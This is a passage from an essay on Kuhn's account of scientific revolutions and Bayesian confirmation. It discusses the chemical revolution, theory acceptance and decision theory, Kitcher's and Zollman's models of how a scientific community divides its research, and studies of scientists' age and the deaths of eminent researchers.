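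Kuhn's later work leaves more room for Bayesians. In his 1990 lecture, he said that evidence plays the same role for both sides wherever their vocabularies match, and that they always match in a great many areas. He also described assessing a statement in two steps. Scientists first decide whether it is a candidate for being true or false, which depends on their vocabulary, and then judge it by something like the normal rules of evidence. A Bayesian could provide those rules, but a statement that fails the first test would have no probability, rather than a low one.

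Alexander Bird saw no general reason why a revolution would change the meanings of perceptual words, although he allowed that it might where a paradigm relies heavily on perception. If he is right, the two sides can usually describe the evidence in terms they both accept. For example, Galileo and a follower of Aristotle could both report that a weight on a chain passed its lowest point thirty times in a minute, whether they thought of it as a pendulum or as a body falling with difficulty.

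However, a neutral description can leave out some of the evidence. Suppose an experienced anatomist recognises a structure under the microscope, and its presence favours one theory by 20 to 1. If supporters of the other theory accept only that the slide shows a dark patch, and dark patches are nearly as common without the structure, the agreed evidence may favour the first theory by only 2 to 1. Bird's exception therefore matters because in such a field the two sides could share a description that is too weak to settle their dispute.

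Earman points out that a historian can usually restate both theories in one language. This shows that the theories are comparable in principle, but scientists need a common language while they are still arguing. Jurkowitz (2008), in *An instrumental bayesianism meets the history of science*, sees a similar limitation in Bayesianism generally, which he regards as a limited formalism for use after the event and a tool for describing normal science.

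### The chemical revolution

The change from phlogiston to oxygen is a good test of these replies because it was one of Kuhn's main examples. Andrew Pyle's *The Rationality of the Chemical Revolution*, in Nola and Sankey's collection, is about this change. Supporters of the two theories disagreed about what burning is, but they largely agreed about weights and gases.

In 1774 Priestley heated the red powder that mercury forms in hot air, and collected a gas in which a candle burned with unusual vigour. He believed that flames go out in a closed vessel because the air fills up with phlogiston, so he concluded that this gas contained hardly any. Lavoisier concluded that the gas was a substance that burning bodies absorb. They still agreed about how to make and test it. Both used a test Priestley had invented, mixing a sample of air with a second gas over water and measuring how much the volume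 shrank.

Supporters of both theories could also agree that metals gain weight when they turn to powder in this way. Suppose this gain has a probability of 0.9 on the oxygen theory and 0.1 on the phlogiston theory, since a metal that gives something off should get lighter. The gain then favours the oxygen theory by 9 to 1. Supporters of phlogiston could argue for a figure higher than 0.1 by proposing that the metal absorbs something else at the same time. This dispute would be about an auxiliary hypothesis and would not affect the weight either side read off the balance.

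In the early 1780s Priestley heated a powder of this kind, made from lead, in the gas now known as hydrogen. The gas disappeared and metallic lead formed. He concluded that the powder had absorbed the gas, which must be phlogiston. On Lavoisier's theory, the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the powder to form water. The two men explained the result differently, but both accepted that a measured volume of gas had vanished and that lead had appeared.

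Henry Cavendish, whose experiments helped to establish that water is a compound, made the kind of comparison that Farmakis's argument rules out. In a 1784 paper he explained his results using phlogiston, described how Lavoisier's theory would account for them, and judged that phlogiston did at least as well. He kept to the older theory, but he understood both and could compare them against the same results.

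The language of chemistry did change in deeper ways. Kuhn pointed out that chemists around 1750 still distinguished substances largely by whether they were solid, liquid or gaseous. They thought water was an element and that being liquid was essential to it. Chemists did not accept until the 1780s that one substance could exist in all three states, and Kuhn thought they could not have discovered that water is made of two gases without this change.

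Hilary Putnam's theory of reference seems to avoid the problem. He held that "water" has always referred to whatever is of the same kind as the samples people first called water, which turned out to be H₂O. Chemists before and after the revolution would then have been talking about the same thing. Kuhn objected that H₂O also includes ice and steam, which "water" did not in 1750. *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Kuukkanen 2010) argues that this criticism succeeds, because a property such as being H₂O may be necessary for being water without being sufficient. But Kuhn agreed that modern chemists can pick out what people in 1750 called water, namely liquid H₂O. Chemists on both sides could therefore weigh the same flask of it, and the Bayesian can use that measurement as shared evidence.

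McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn followed neither Putnam's approach nor the older view that a description fixes what a word refers to. On McDowell's reading, understanding the vocabulary of a past paradigm means recognising the problems scientists developed it to solve. This account works well for "dephlogisticated air", which seems a strange name for oxygen until one knows that Priestley wanted to explain why flames go out in closed vessels.

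A later dispute in chemistry fits Farmakis's argument better. Around 1800 Claude-Louis Berthollet held that the proportions of the elements in a compound can vary, while Joseph-Louis Proust held that they are fixed. When the proportions varied between samples, Berthollet saw a compound and Proust saw a physical mixture. They could agree about the weights, which gave them a neutral description of the evidence. But if Proust expected mixtures to be common, varying weights were about as probable on his theory as on Berthollet's, so the evidence did not favour either theory by much.

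### Does history support the thesis?

In 2015 Moti Mizrahi concluded that there are no good arguments for Kuhn's thesis about classification. The obvious deductive argument is that words refer to different things after a revolution, so the old and new theories must be incommensurable. Mizrahi objected that a word can refer to different things in two compatible classifications, as "kid" refers to a child in ordinary speech and to a young goat in animal classification. He also suggested that a new theory might add to an old one without replacing it, since there could be oxygen even if phlogiston exists. He countered the inductive argument from historical examples with an episode in which ideas about anastomoses, the connections between blood vessels, developed continuously.

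The example of "kid" is weak because nobody offers the two classifications as rival accounts of the same animals. In her survey of the dispute, *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's Model*, Kindi (2015) argues that incommensurable theories conflict only when people want a single account of one subject, as physicists and chemists usually do.

Lydia Patton replied to Mizrahi that Kuhn's argument is an inference to the best explanation. Kindi rejects this too, because a change in classification is part of what Kuhn means by a paradigm shift and so can't also explain why such shifts happen. James Marcum's *What's the Support for Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis?* appeals to historians' experience, such as Kuhn's struggle to understand Aristotle while assuming Newton's idea of motion. That is good evidence of a gap between Aristotle and a modern reader, but much weaker evidence of one between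 scientists on opposite sides of a revolution, who did not have to recover a lost vocabulary from old books.

Kindi thinks the search for historical support is mistaken, because Kuhn's main reasons are not historical. Kuhn argued, for instance, that a new theory has to treat as normal what the old one treated as an anomaly, so their predictions must differ somewhere. Scientists could avoid all such conflicts by applying a theory only to facts they already know, but this would end research. Kuhn himself distrusted historical confirmation because he thought a person with a theory to confirm can always write history that confirms it.

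These reasons do make it likely that new theories will conflict with old ones. But two theories can make different predictions only about something they both describe. A Bayesian needs that shared description, and Farmakis's argument denies that it exists. We also can't work out from first principles how much of the evidence the two sides described in the same way in any particular case. Kindi reports that when people asked Kuhn whether some development was normal or revolutionary, he used to answer that he didn't know, because finding out would take historical research.

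## Believing a theory, working on it, and agreeing as a community

Supporters of rival paradigms may describe the evidence in the same words, agree on how probable it makes each theory, and still spend their careers on different theories. Posterior probabilities concern whether a theory is true, but for Kuhn, choosing a paradigm meant committing to a way of doing research, with its own problems, instruments and standards. A scientist can make that commitment without being confident that the theory is true, and can be confident in a theory she doesn't want to work on.

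### What it means to choose a theory

Earman, whose argument Worrall discusses in Nola and Sankey's collection, thought that Kuhn's idea of theory choice does not fit a Bayesian account. If a physicist has considered all the evidence and given a theory a probability of 0.75, she might accept it by raising the probability to 1. Earman called this folly, because she has learned nothing new since she settled on 0.75. Or she might keep the probability at 0.75 but act as if she had no doubts, working on the theory all day and giving her graduate students projects that assume it. In that case, "accepting" the theory is a decision about how to spend her time, not a judgment about how well the evidence supports it.

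Earman allowed that someone could accept a theory whose probability was already very close to 1, but thought such cases were rare. Worrall thinks they are common for less ambitious claims, such as that the heart pumps blood round the body. He agrees with Earman about fundamental theories, because so many earlier ones turned out to be false. The theories that win scientific revolutions are fundamental ones, so scientists should be especially slow to believe them outright.

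Worrall argues that Kuhn went wrong by treating theory choice as one judgment when it is several. A scientist can have separate opinions about which theory the evidence currently favours, whether any of the theories is true, and which one is worth working on, as Brewster did about light. Worrall thinks Bayesians make a similar mistake by ranking theories on a single scale. He admits it is hard to say what "favoured by the evidence" means if not "more likely to be true than the rivals". But a Bayesian can keep the first two opinions apart by reserving most of the probability for the catch-all. A probability cannot by itself express the third opinion, about what to work on.

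Worrall points out that a rule of always working on the best-supported theory would condemn the great innovators, who start on a theory before it has the best support and then give it that support through their work. Lakatos, at the other extreme, held that a physicist in 1920 could rationally pursue any classical project, provided he admitted that relativity was ahead. Paul Feyerabend called this anarchism in disguise. Worrall replies that the admission matters, since it is hard to get a creationist to make the equivalent one about Darwin. But he agrees that good reasoning requires more than admitting which theory is ahead. If someone backs a theory that is far behind, it is fair to ask exactly how she plans to improve it.

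Bayesians can't ignore acceptance, because the historical record mostly shows which theories scientists accepted. Maher (2023), in *Acceptance in Bayesian Philosophy of Science*, opens with an old account of how chemists came to accept the oxygen theory. Berthollet declared himself a convert in 1785 and other leading French chemists joined him, but Priestley never did, and none of them recorded a degree of belief in the theory.

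One way to connect acceptance with probability is to treat accepting a theory as a decision with possible gains and losses. *Rationality, Theory Acceptance and Decision Theory* (Kaufmann, 1998) describes the philosopher Isaac Levi's version, in which a scientist weighs the value of new information against the risk of error. Suppose that accepting a bold theory is worth 5 if it is true and −2 if it is false, and that its probability is 0.4. Its expected value is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. A vaguer claim with a probability of 0.9 might be worth only 1 if true and −2 if false, which gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. On these numbers, the scientist should accept the bold theory, although she thinks it is probably false. This captures the appeal of scope, but many people would hesitate to say that she accepts the theory. It would be more natural to say that she has adopted it as a working assumption.

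### Was Kuhn's target rationality or truth?

McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, argues that Kuhn's first readers were wrong to think he was attacking the rationality of science. Kuhn held that scientists have good reasons for changing paradigms, and that values such as accuracy and scope are, roughly speaking, permanent features of science. He was radical in denying that successive theories come closer to a true account of what the world contains. He thought that later theories solve more puzzles than earlier ones, but that in some respects Einstein's physics is closer to Aristotle's than to Newton's.

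McMullin supports his reading by comparing revolutions of different depths. The discovery of X-rays changed how physicists used certain equipment but barely changed electromagnetic theory. The oxygen theory gave chemists a new framework, but as far as McMullin can tell, Priestley and Lavoisier judged theories by much the same criteria. Only the change from Aristotle's physics to Newton's, which took about 150 years, altered what scientists counted as good evidence. Even then, Galileo tried to defeat Aristotle's physics partly on its own terms. So in most revolutions the two sides share enough standards to argue rationally.

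If Kuhn was right about truth, scientists may neither need true theories nor be able to get them, which is a problem for a Bayesian who calculates the probability that a theory is true. She can fix this fairly simply by assigning a probability instead to a statement such as "over the next twenty years, research based on this theory will solve more problems than research based on its rival". This statement is either true or false, and evidence bears on it, so Bayes' theorem still applies. She might give it a probability of 0.6 even if she is sure that neither theory is true. However, people who disagree about which problems matter will also disagree about what would make the statement true.

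McMullin thinks no such repair is necessary, because Kuhn was wrong to separate reasons for choosing a theory from reasons for believing it. His example is again Copernicus's system, whose early appeal Kuhn called aesthetic. McMullin objects that Copernicus could explain things that Ptolemy could only stipulate, such as why Venus and Mercury never appear far from the sun. Ptolemy had to require that the centres of their small circles always lie on the line from the earth to the sun. In Copernicus's system, the two planets stay near the sun in the sky because their orbits are inside the earth's. McMullin thinks this explanation was evidence that the earth really moves, and he finds it hard to see why astronomers would have cared about it if they had only wanted predictions.

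The example is good evidence against the label "aesthetic", but weaker evidence that astronomers were aiming at truth. Someone who cares only about prediction also has reason to prefer a theory with fewer arbitrary stipulations, because theories specially adjusted to fit the known facts often fail to fit new ones.

### Why work on an improbable theory?

Whether probability concerns truth or future success, a scientist deciding what to work on also has to consider how valuable success would be. Bayesians usually do this by calculating expected utility, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

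Suppose a physicist gives an established theory a probability of 0.8 and a new one a probability of 0.1. A year's work on the established theory has a 0.9 chance of producing a modest result, worth 1 unit, so its expected value is 0.9. If the new theory is true, a year's work on it has an even chance of producing a result that would transform the field, worth 30 units. If it is false, the year is wasted. The expected value of a year's work on the new theory is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 = 1.5. She should work on the new theory, although she thinks the old one is eight times as probable.

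This makes early converts look much less mysterious than Kuhn's talk of faith does. They only have to think that the new paradigm offers enough to justify the risk. They need not believe that it is true, or even probably true.

A Bayesian can also use this calculation to state Worrall's demand for a plan. The even chance of success depends on the physicist having some idea of how to develop the theory. If its supporters have run out of ideas and the chance is only 1 in 50, the expected value falls to 0.06, and she should do something else even if the theory is as probable as before. Two scientists who assign the same probabilities may also choose differently because they value the outcomes differently. A researcher who needs a result within two years to keep her job has good reason to prefer the modest option.

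### When the values themselves change

Kaufmann argues that expected utility still can't account for the replacement of one theory by another. Levi and the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had distinguished several ways for a body of beliefs to change. In an expansion a scientist adds a belief, in a contraction she gives one up, and in a replacement she moves to a theory that contradicts her old one. Kaufmann grants that Bayesians can describe the expansions and contractions of normal science, using conditionalization for expansions and a kind of conditionalization in reverse for contractions. But he thinks they can't describe replacement in a revolution.

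Part of Kaufmann's case is Earman's point that nobody can conditionalize on a theory nobody has formulated. The rest concerns values. Kaufmann uses Gärdenfors's idea of entrenchment, which is how reluctant people are to give up a belief because of its importance to their inquiries. Entrenchment differs from probability. A physicist may be surer of what she had for breakfast than of the conservation of energy, but giving up the conservation of energy would disrupt her work far more. According to Kaufmann, a revolution changes which beliefs are most entrenched and which results scientists care about. In Kuhn's example, chemists who believed in phlogiston thought the colours and tastes of substances mattered more than their weights, while chemists after Lavoisier and John Dalton thought the opposite.

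Here is how such a change could affect a decision. Suppose a chemist scores each theory out of 10 for how well it deals with weights and with qualities such as colour:

| Theory | Weights | Qualities | Total if qualities count for 70% | Total if weights count for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Phlogiston | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

A chemist prefers the phlogiston theory while she cares more about explaining the qualities of substances than their weights. She switches to the oxygen theory when those priorities reverse, without having learned anything new about either theory. Whether the switch was a mistake depends on whether she judges it by her old values or her new ones. Expected utility theory takes her values as given, so it can't settle which ones she should have.

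Kaufmann is right about this limit, but he overstates what follows. The physicist in the earlier example could move from the old theory to the new one without changing her values, because someone found a promising way to develop the new one. Some apparent changes in values may also be changes in belief. McMullin treats prediction and explanation as the goals of science and most other values as means to those goals, which scientists learn to trust partly through experience. A chemist might start to care about weights because she has learned that attention to them leads to better predictions. A Bayesian can describe this as a change in her beliefs. It is harder to say how much of the chemical revolution was like this.

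Kaufmann suggests that a theory of scientific rationality should cover values in much more depth, perhaps by using methods that management experts have developed for decisions with several competing objectives. But users of these methods generally have to decide for themselves how much each objective matters. The methods would organise the chemist's decision, but she would still have to judge whether colours or weights should count for more.

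### Can a community choose?

Kuhn held that the community of specialists, rather than any individual member, makes the effective decision between paradigms. Earman found this puzzling, and Kaufmann develops the objection. If the members disagree, the community can't rationally decide to agree. It could hold a vote, but Arrow's theorem limits what a voting rule can do, and scientists don't choose theories by voting anyway. Expelling the dissenters and announcing that everyone left agrees would be circular, because a scientific community is supposed to consist of the people who share a paradigm.

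Kuhn argued more convincingly that a scientific community needs some disagreement. In a passage that Kaufmann quotes, he wrote that it is "vitally important that different individuals decide in different ways", because even scientists' most careful judgements may be wrong. If everyone took up each new theory as soon as it appeared, nobody would stay with an old one long enough to find out what it could do, but if they all waited for strong evidence, the new theory would never be developed enough to produce any. Kuhn suggested that shared values spread the risk better than a shared rule would, since people apply the same values differently.

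A community can improve its chance of solving a problem by having some members work on an approach that is less likely to succeed. Suppose approach A has a 0.65 chance of success if everyone works on it. If some people move to approach B, A's chance drops to 0.6, and B has a chance of 0.3. If the two are independent, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.72. The move helps because the last few people on A were adding little to its chance of success.

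The advantage of the split depends on how the two approaches' chances of success are related. If B could succeed only where A did too, the split would give only a 0.6 chance of success, and everyone should have stayed on A. If the approaches instead rest on incompatible theories, and each can succeed only if its theory is true, then they can't both succeed, and the chance that one of them does is 0.9. Rival paradigms are probably closer to the second case, which strengthens Kuhn's argument.

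### Kitcher on the division of labour

The philosopher Philip Kitcher turned this reasoning into a model in 1990. He asked how a community should divide its members between two methods when each method's chance of success depends on how many people use it, and whether scientists left to themselves would divide that way. If each scientist simply works on the most promising method, they all choose the same one. In the example above, everyone would choose A and the community would miss the better arrangement.

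Kitcher's answer was that ambition can help. Suppose there are ten scientists, whoever solves the problem gets the credit, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. If all ten work on A, each has a 0.65/10 = 0.065 chance of the credit. If eight work on A and two on B, each scientist's chance is about 0.6/8 = 0.075 on A and 0.3/2 = 0.15 on B, ignoring the possibility that both methods succeed. A scientist who wants credit therefore has a reason to choose the less crowded method, even if she agrees with everyone else that it is less likely to work.

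Ambitious scientists will not necessarily stop at the best division. In the example, a ninth or eighth person on A might still gain by moving even when the community would be better off if she stayed. Kitcher argued that ambitious scientists may nevertheless get closer to the best division than scientists who care only about backing the most probable theory.

Kuhn thought that scientists work on different theories because they judge the theories differently. In Kitcher's model, they can agree completely about how probable each theory is and still work on different ones, because they are competing for rewards.

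### Zollman's networks

In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when scientists work on whatever they currently think is best, using a model that economists had developed for people who learn from their neighbours. His scientists have an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses the method she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs by Bayes's theorem on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

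The convergence theorems assume that evidence keeps arriving whatever people believe. In Zollman's model, evidence about the new method arrives only while somebody is using it. If a run of unlucky results persuades everyone to give it up, they never find out that they were wrong.

Suppose the established method works half the time, while the new one works either 60 or 40 percent of the time. Six scientists each give odds of 2 to 1 that the new method is better, and in fact it is. Each success multiplies these odds by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Each scientist tries the new method ten times. Five of them get five successes and five failures, which leaves their odds unchanged, but the sixth gets only three successes. She has four more failures than successes, which divides her odds by about 5.

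If all six see every result, each now has odds of about 0.4 to 1, so they all return to the established method and abandon the better one.

Suppose the scientists sit in a ring and hear only from the two people next to them. The unlucky scientist and her neighbours give up the new method, but the other three have seen nothing to discourage them and continue with it. If they get the average result of six successes in ten, each such result multiplies the odds on the new method by 2.25 for everyone who hears of it. After two more rounds the unlucky scientist's neighbours have returned to the new method, and she returns to it one round later.

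In Zollman's simulations, communities in which everyone shared results with everyone else reached agreement fastest, but they agreed on the worse method more often than less connected communities did. Every individual in the model follows Bayes's theorem, so individual rationality doesn't ensure that the group will find the better theory.

Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria cause ulcers, but in 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. In the 2010 paper that discusses this case, Zollman also found that stubbornness can preserve diversity, as poor communication can. If scientists start with strong opinions, they keep testing different theories for a while even when everyone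 hears about every result. But if they are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may go on disagreeing indefinitely, so he concluded that diversity is useful only if it eventually ends.

This gives some support to Kuhn's tolerance of hold-outs. A scientist who sticks with an unpopular theory may be useful to her community even if her opinion is poorly supported, because she keeps producing evidence that nobody else would collect.

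Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) reran the model with a wide range of settings and found that less communication helps only when the problem is hard, for instance because there are few scientists, each has little data, or the two methods are almost equally good. In the example above, the chance that one round of pooled results would lead all six scientists to give up the better method is between 4 and 5 percent. If each had tried it a hundred times instead of ten, the chance would be less than one in a million. The three concluded that cutting communication is generally bad advice.

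Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja (2020) instead changed some of the model's assumptions, such as how scientists interact and decide which theory to pursue, and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on them. The ulcer case shows that one misleading result can stop a line of research, but not how often that happens. Revolutions may be among the hard problems, since the evidence for a young paradigm is usually thin, but no simulation can establish that they are.

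### Do younger scientists accept new theories first?

A community can also change its mind without any of its members doing so. Imagine a field of 100 scientists, 70 of whom hold an old theory. Over a decade, 30 of those 70 retire, and the field hires 30 young scientists who hold the new theory. Support for the old theory falls from 70 percent to 40 percent, although nobody has updated on any evidence. The physicist Max Planck thought that new truths usually win this way, because their opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up used to them. Kuhn quoted him on this with some sympathy.

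In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim by looking at when British scientists accepted that species evolve, in the decade after *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. The scientists who still rejected evolution at the end of the decade were on average about ten years older than those who had accepted it. But among those who changed their minds, age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how soon they did so. Hektoen International, which describes the study as following the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869, slightly overstates the result when it reports that age had no influence.

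Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring belief. It records what scientists said they thought about a theory, but it can't show how confident they were, and a cautious scientist may change her mind years before saying so in print. It also concerns evolution in general, which scientists accepted much more readily than natural selection, Darwin's explanation of it. For a Bayesian, the result suggests that a scientist's odds against a new theory don't depend much on how long she has worked with the old one.

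Other revolutions don't follow a simple pattern either. According to Hektoen International, older scientists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones. The first supporters of the oxygen theory were mostly middle-aged, and younger chemists became noticeably more willing to accept it only some years later, when most of the field was already switching to it. One possible reason is that established scientists risk less by supporting a theory that may fail.

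Age seems to matter more for what scientists work on. Diverse Education reports a study by Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya, who looked for new terms in biomedical papers and checked how long the researchers using them had been in the field. Scientists earlier in their careers were more likely, on average, to try out newer ideas in their papers. Pittwire (2026) described research from Pittsburgh and Chicago in which older scientists produced fewer disruptive ideas than younger ones. Its example is Einstein, who transformed physics in his twenties and later campaigned against quantum mechanics. These findings are compatible with the study of Darwin's readers, because an older biologist may accept a new theory as quickly as anyone else and still prefer to spend the last ten years of her career finishing the work she knows how to do.

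### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, took Planck's remark more literally. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61, and measured what happened to the scientists' subfields.

They defined each subfield by starting from a paper on which the scientist was the senior author and collecting the articles closest to it in subject, using keywords, titles and abstracts. This kept the definition independent of who cited or worked with whom. They then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive, matching them on factors such as the scientist's age and the number of citations. If publication changed after a death in the first group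 but not in the same way in the second, the death was probably responsible.

The change depended on who was writing the papers:

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| All papers | +5% (too uncertain to distinguish from no change) |
| By the dead scientist's collaborators | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| By everyone else, among the most cited 1% of papers | +38% |

Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers addressed its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield increased by about 14 percent, while the number that cited some did not increase.

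Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that these outsiders had stayed away because leading scientists used their power over grants and journals to keep rivals out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 scientists sat on the panels that assess grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. The effect was larger where the dead scientist had been especially eminent, which suggests that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous person. Collaborators may also have kept outsiders away after the death. In the most eminent scientists' subfields, outsiders' papers increased by about 14 percent where few collaborators had served on grant panels, and did not increase where more of them had. This comparison is less secure, because it relies on fewer subfields and on differences between them that the deaths did not create.

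The study therefore provides considerable evidence about control of a field but almost none about belief, because it counts papers and grants and didn't ask the newcomers what they thought was true. They may not have changed their minds at all. Suppose an outsider thinks her idea has a 0.4 chance of working, but only a 0.25 chance of a fair hearing while the leading scientist is alive. Her chance of success is then 0.1, so she stays with her present work, which offers a 0.2 chance. After the scientist dies, she puts the chance of a fair hearing at 0.75. Her chance of success is now 0.3, so she moves, although she still thinks her idea has a 0.4 chance of working.

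The results also concern normal science rather than revolutions. Azoulay and his colleagues chose biomedicine partly because its basic framework has been stable for decades, and they found that the newcomers' papers did not radically disrupt the subfields they joined. They suspect that paradigm shifts are different, because scientists lose a lot by resisting or ignoring a new paradigm once it has emerged. That may be true of a paradigm with strong evidence behind it, but a young one has little, so its progress may depend on the same things that kept these outsiders away.
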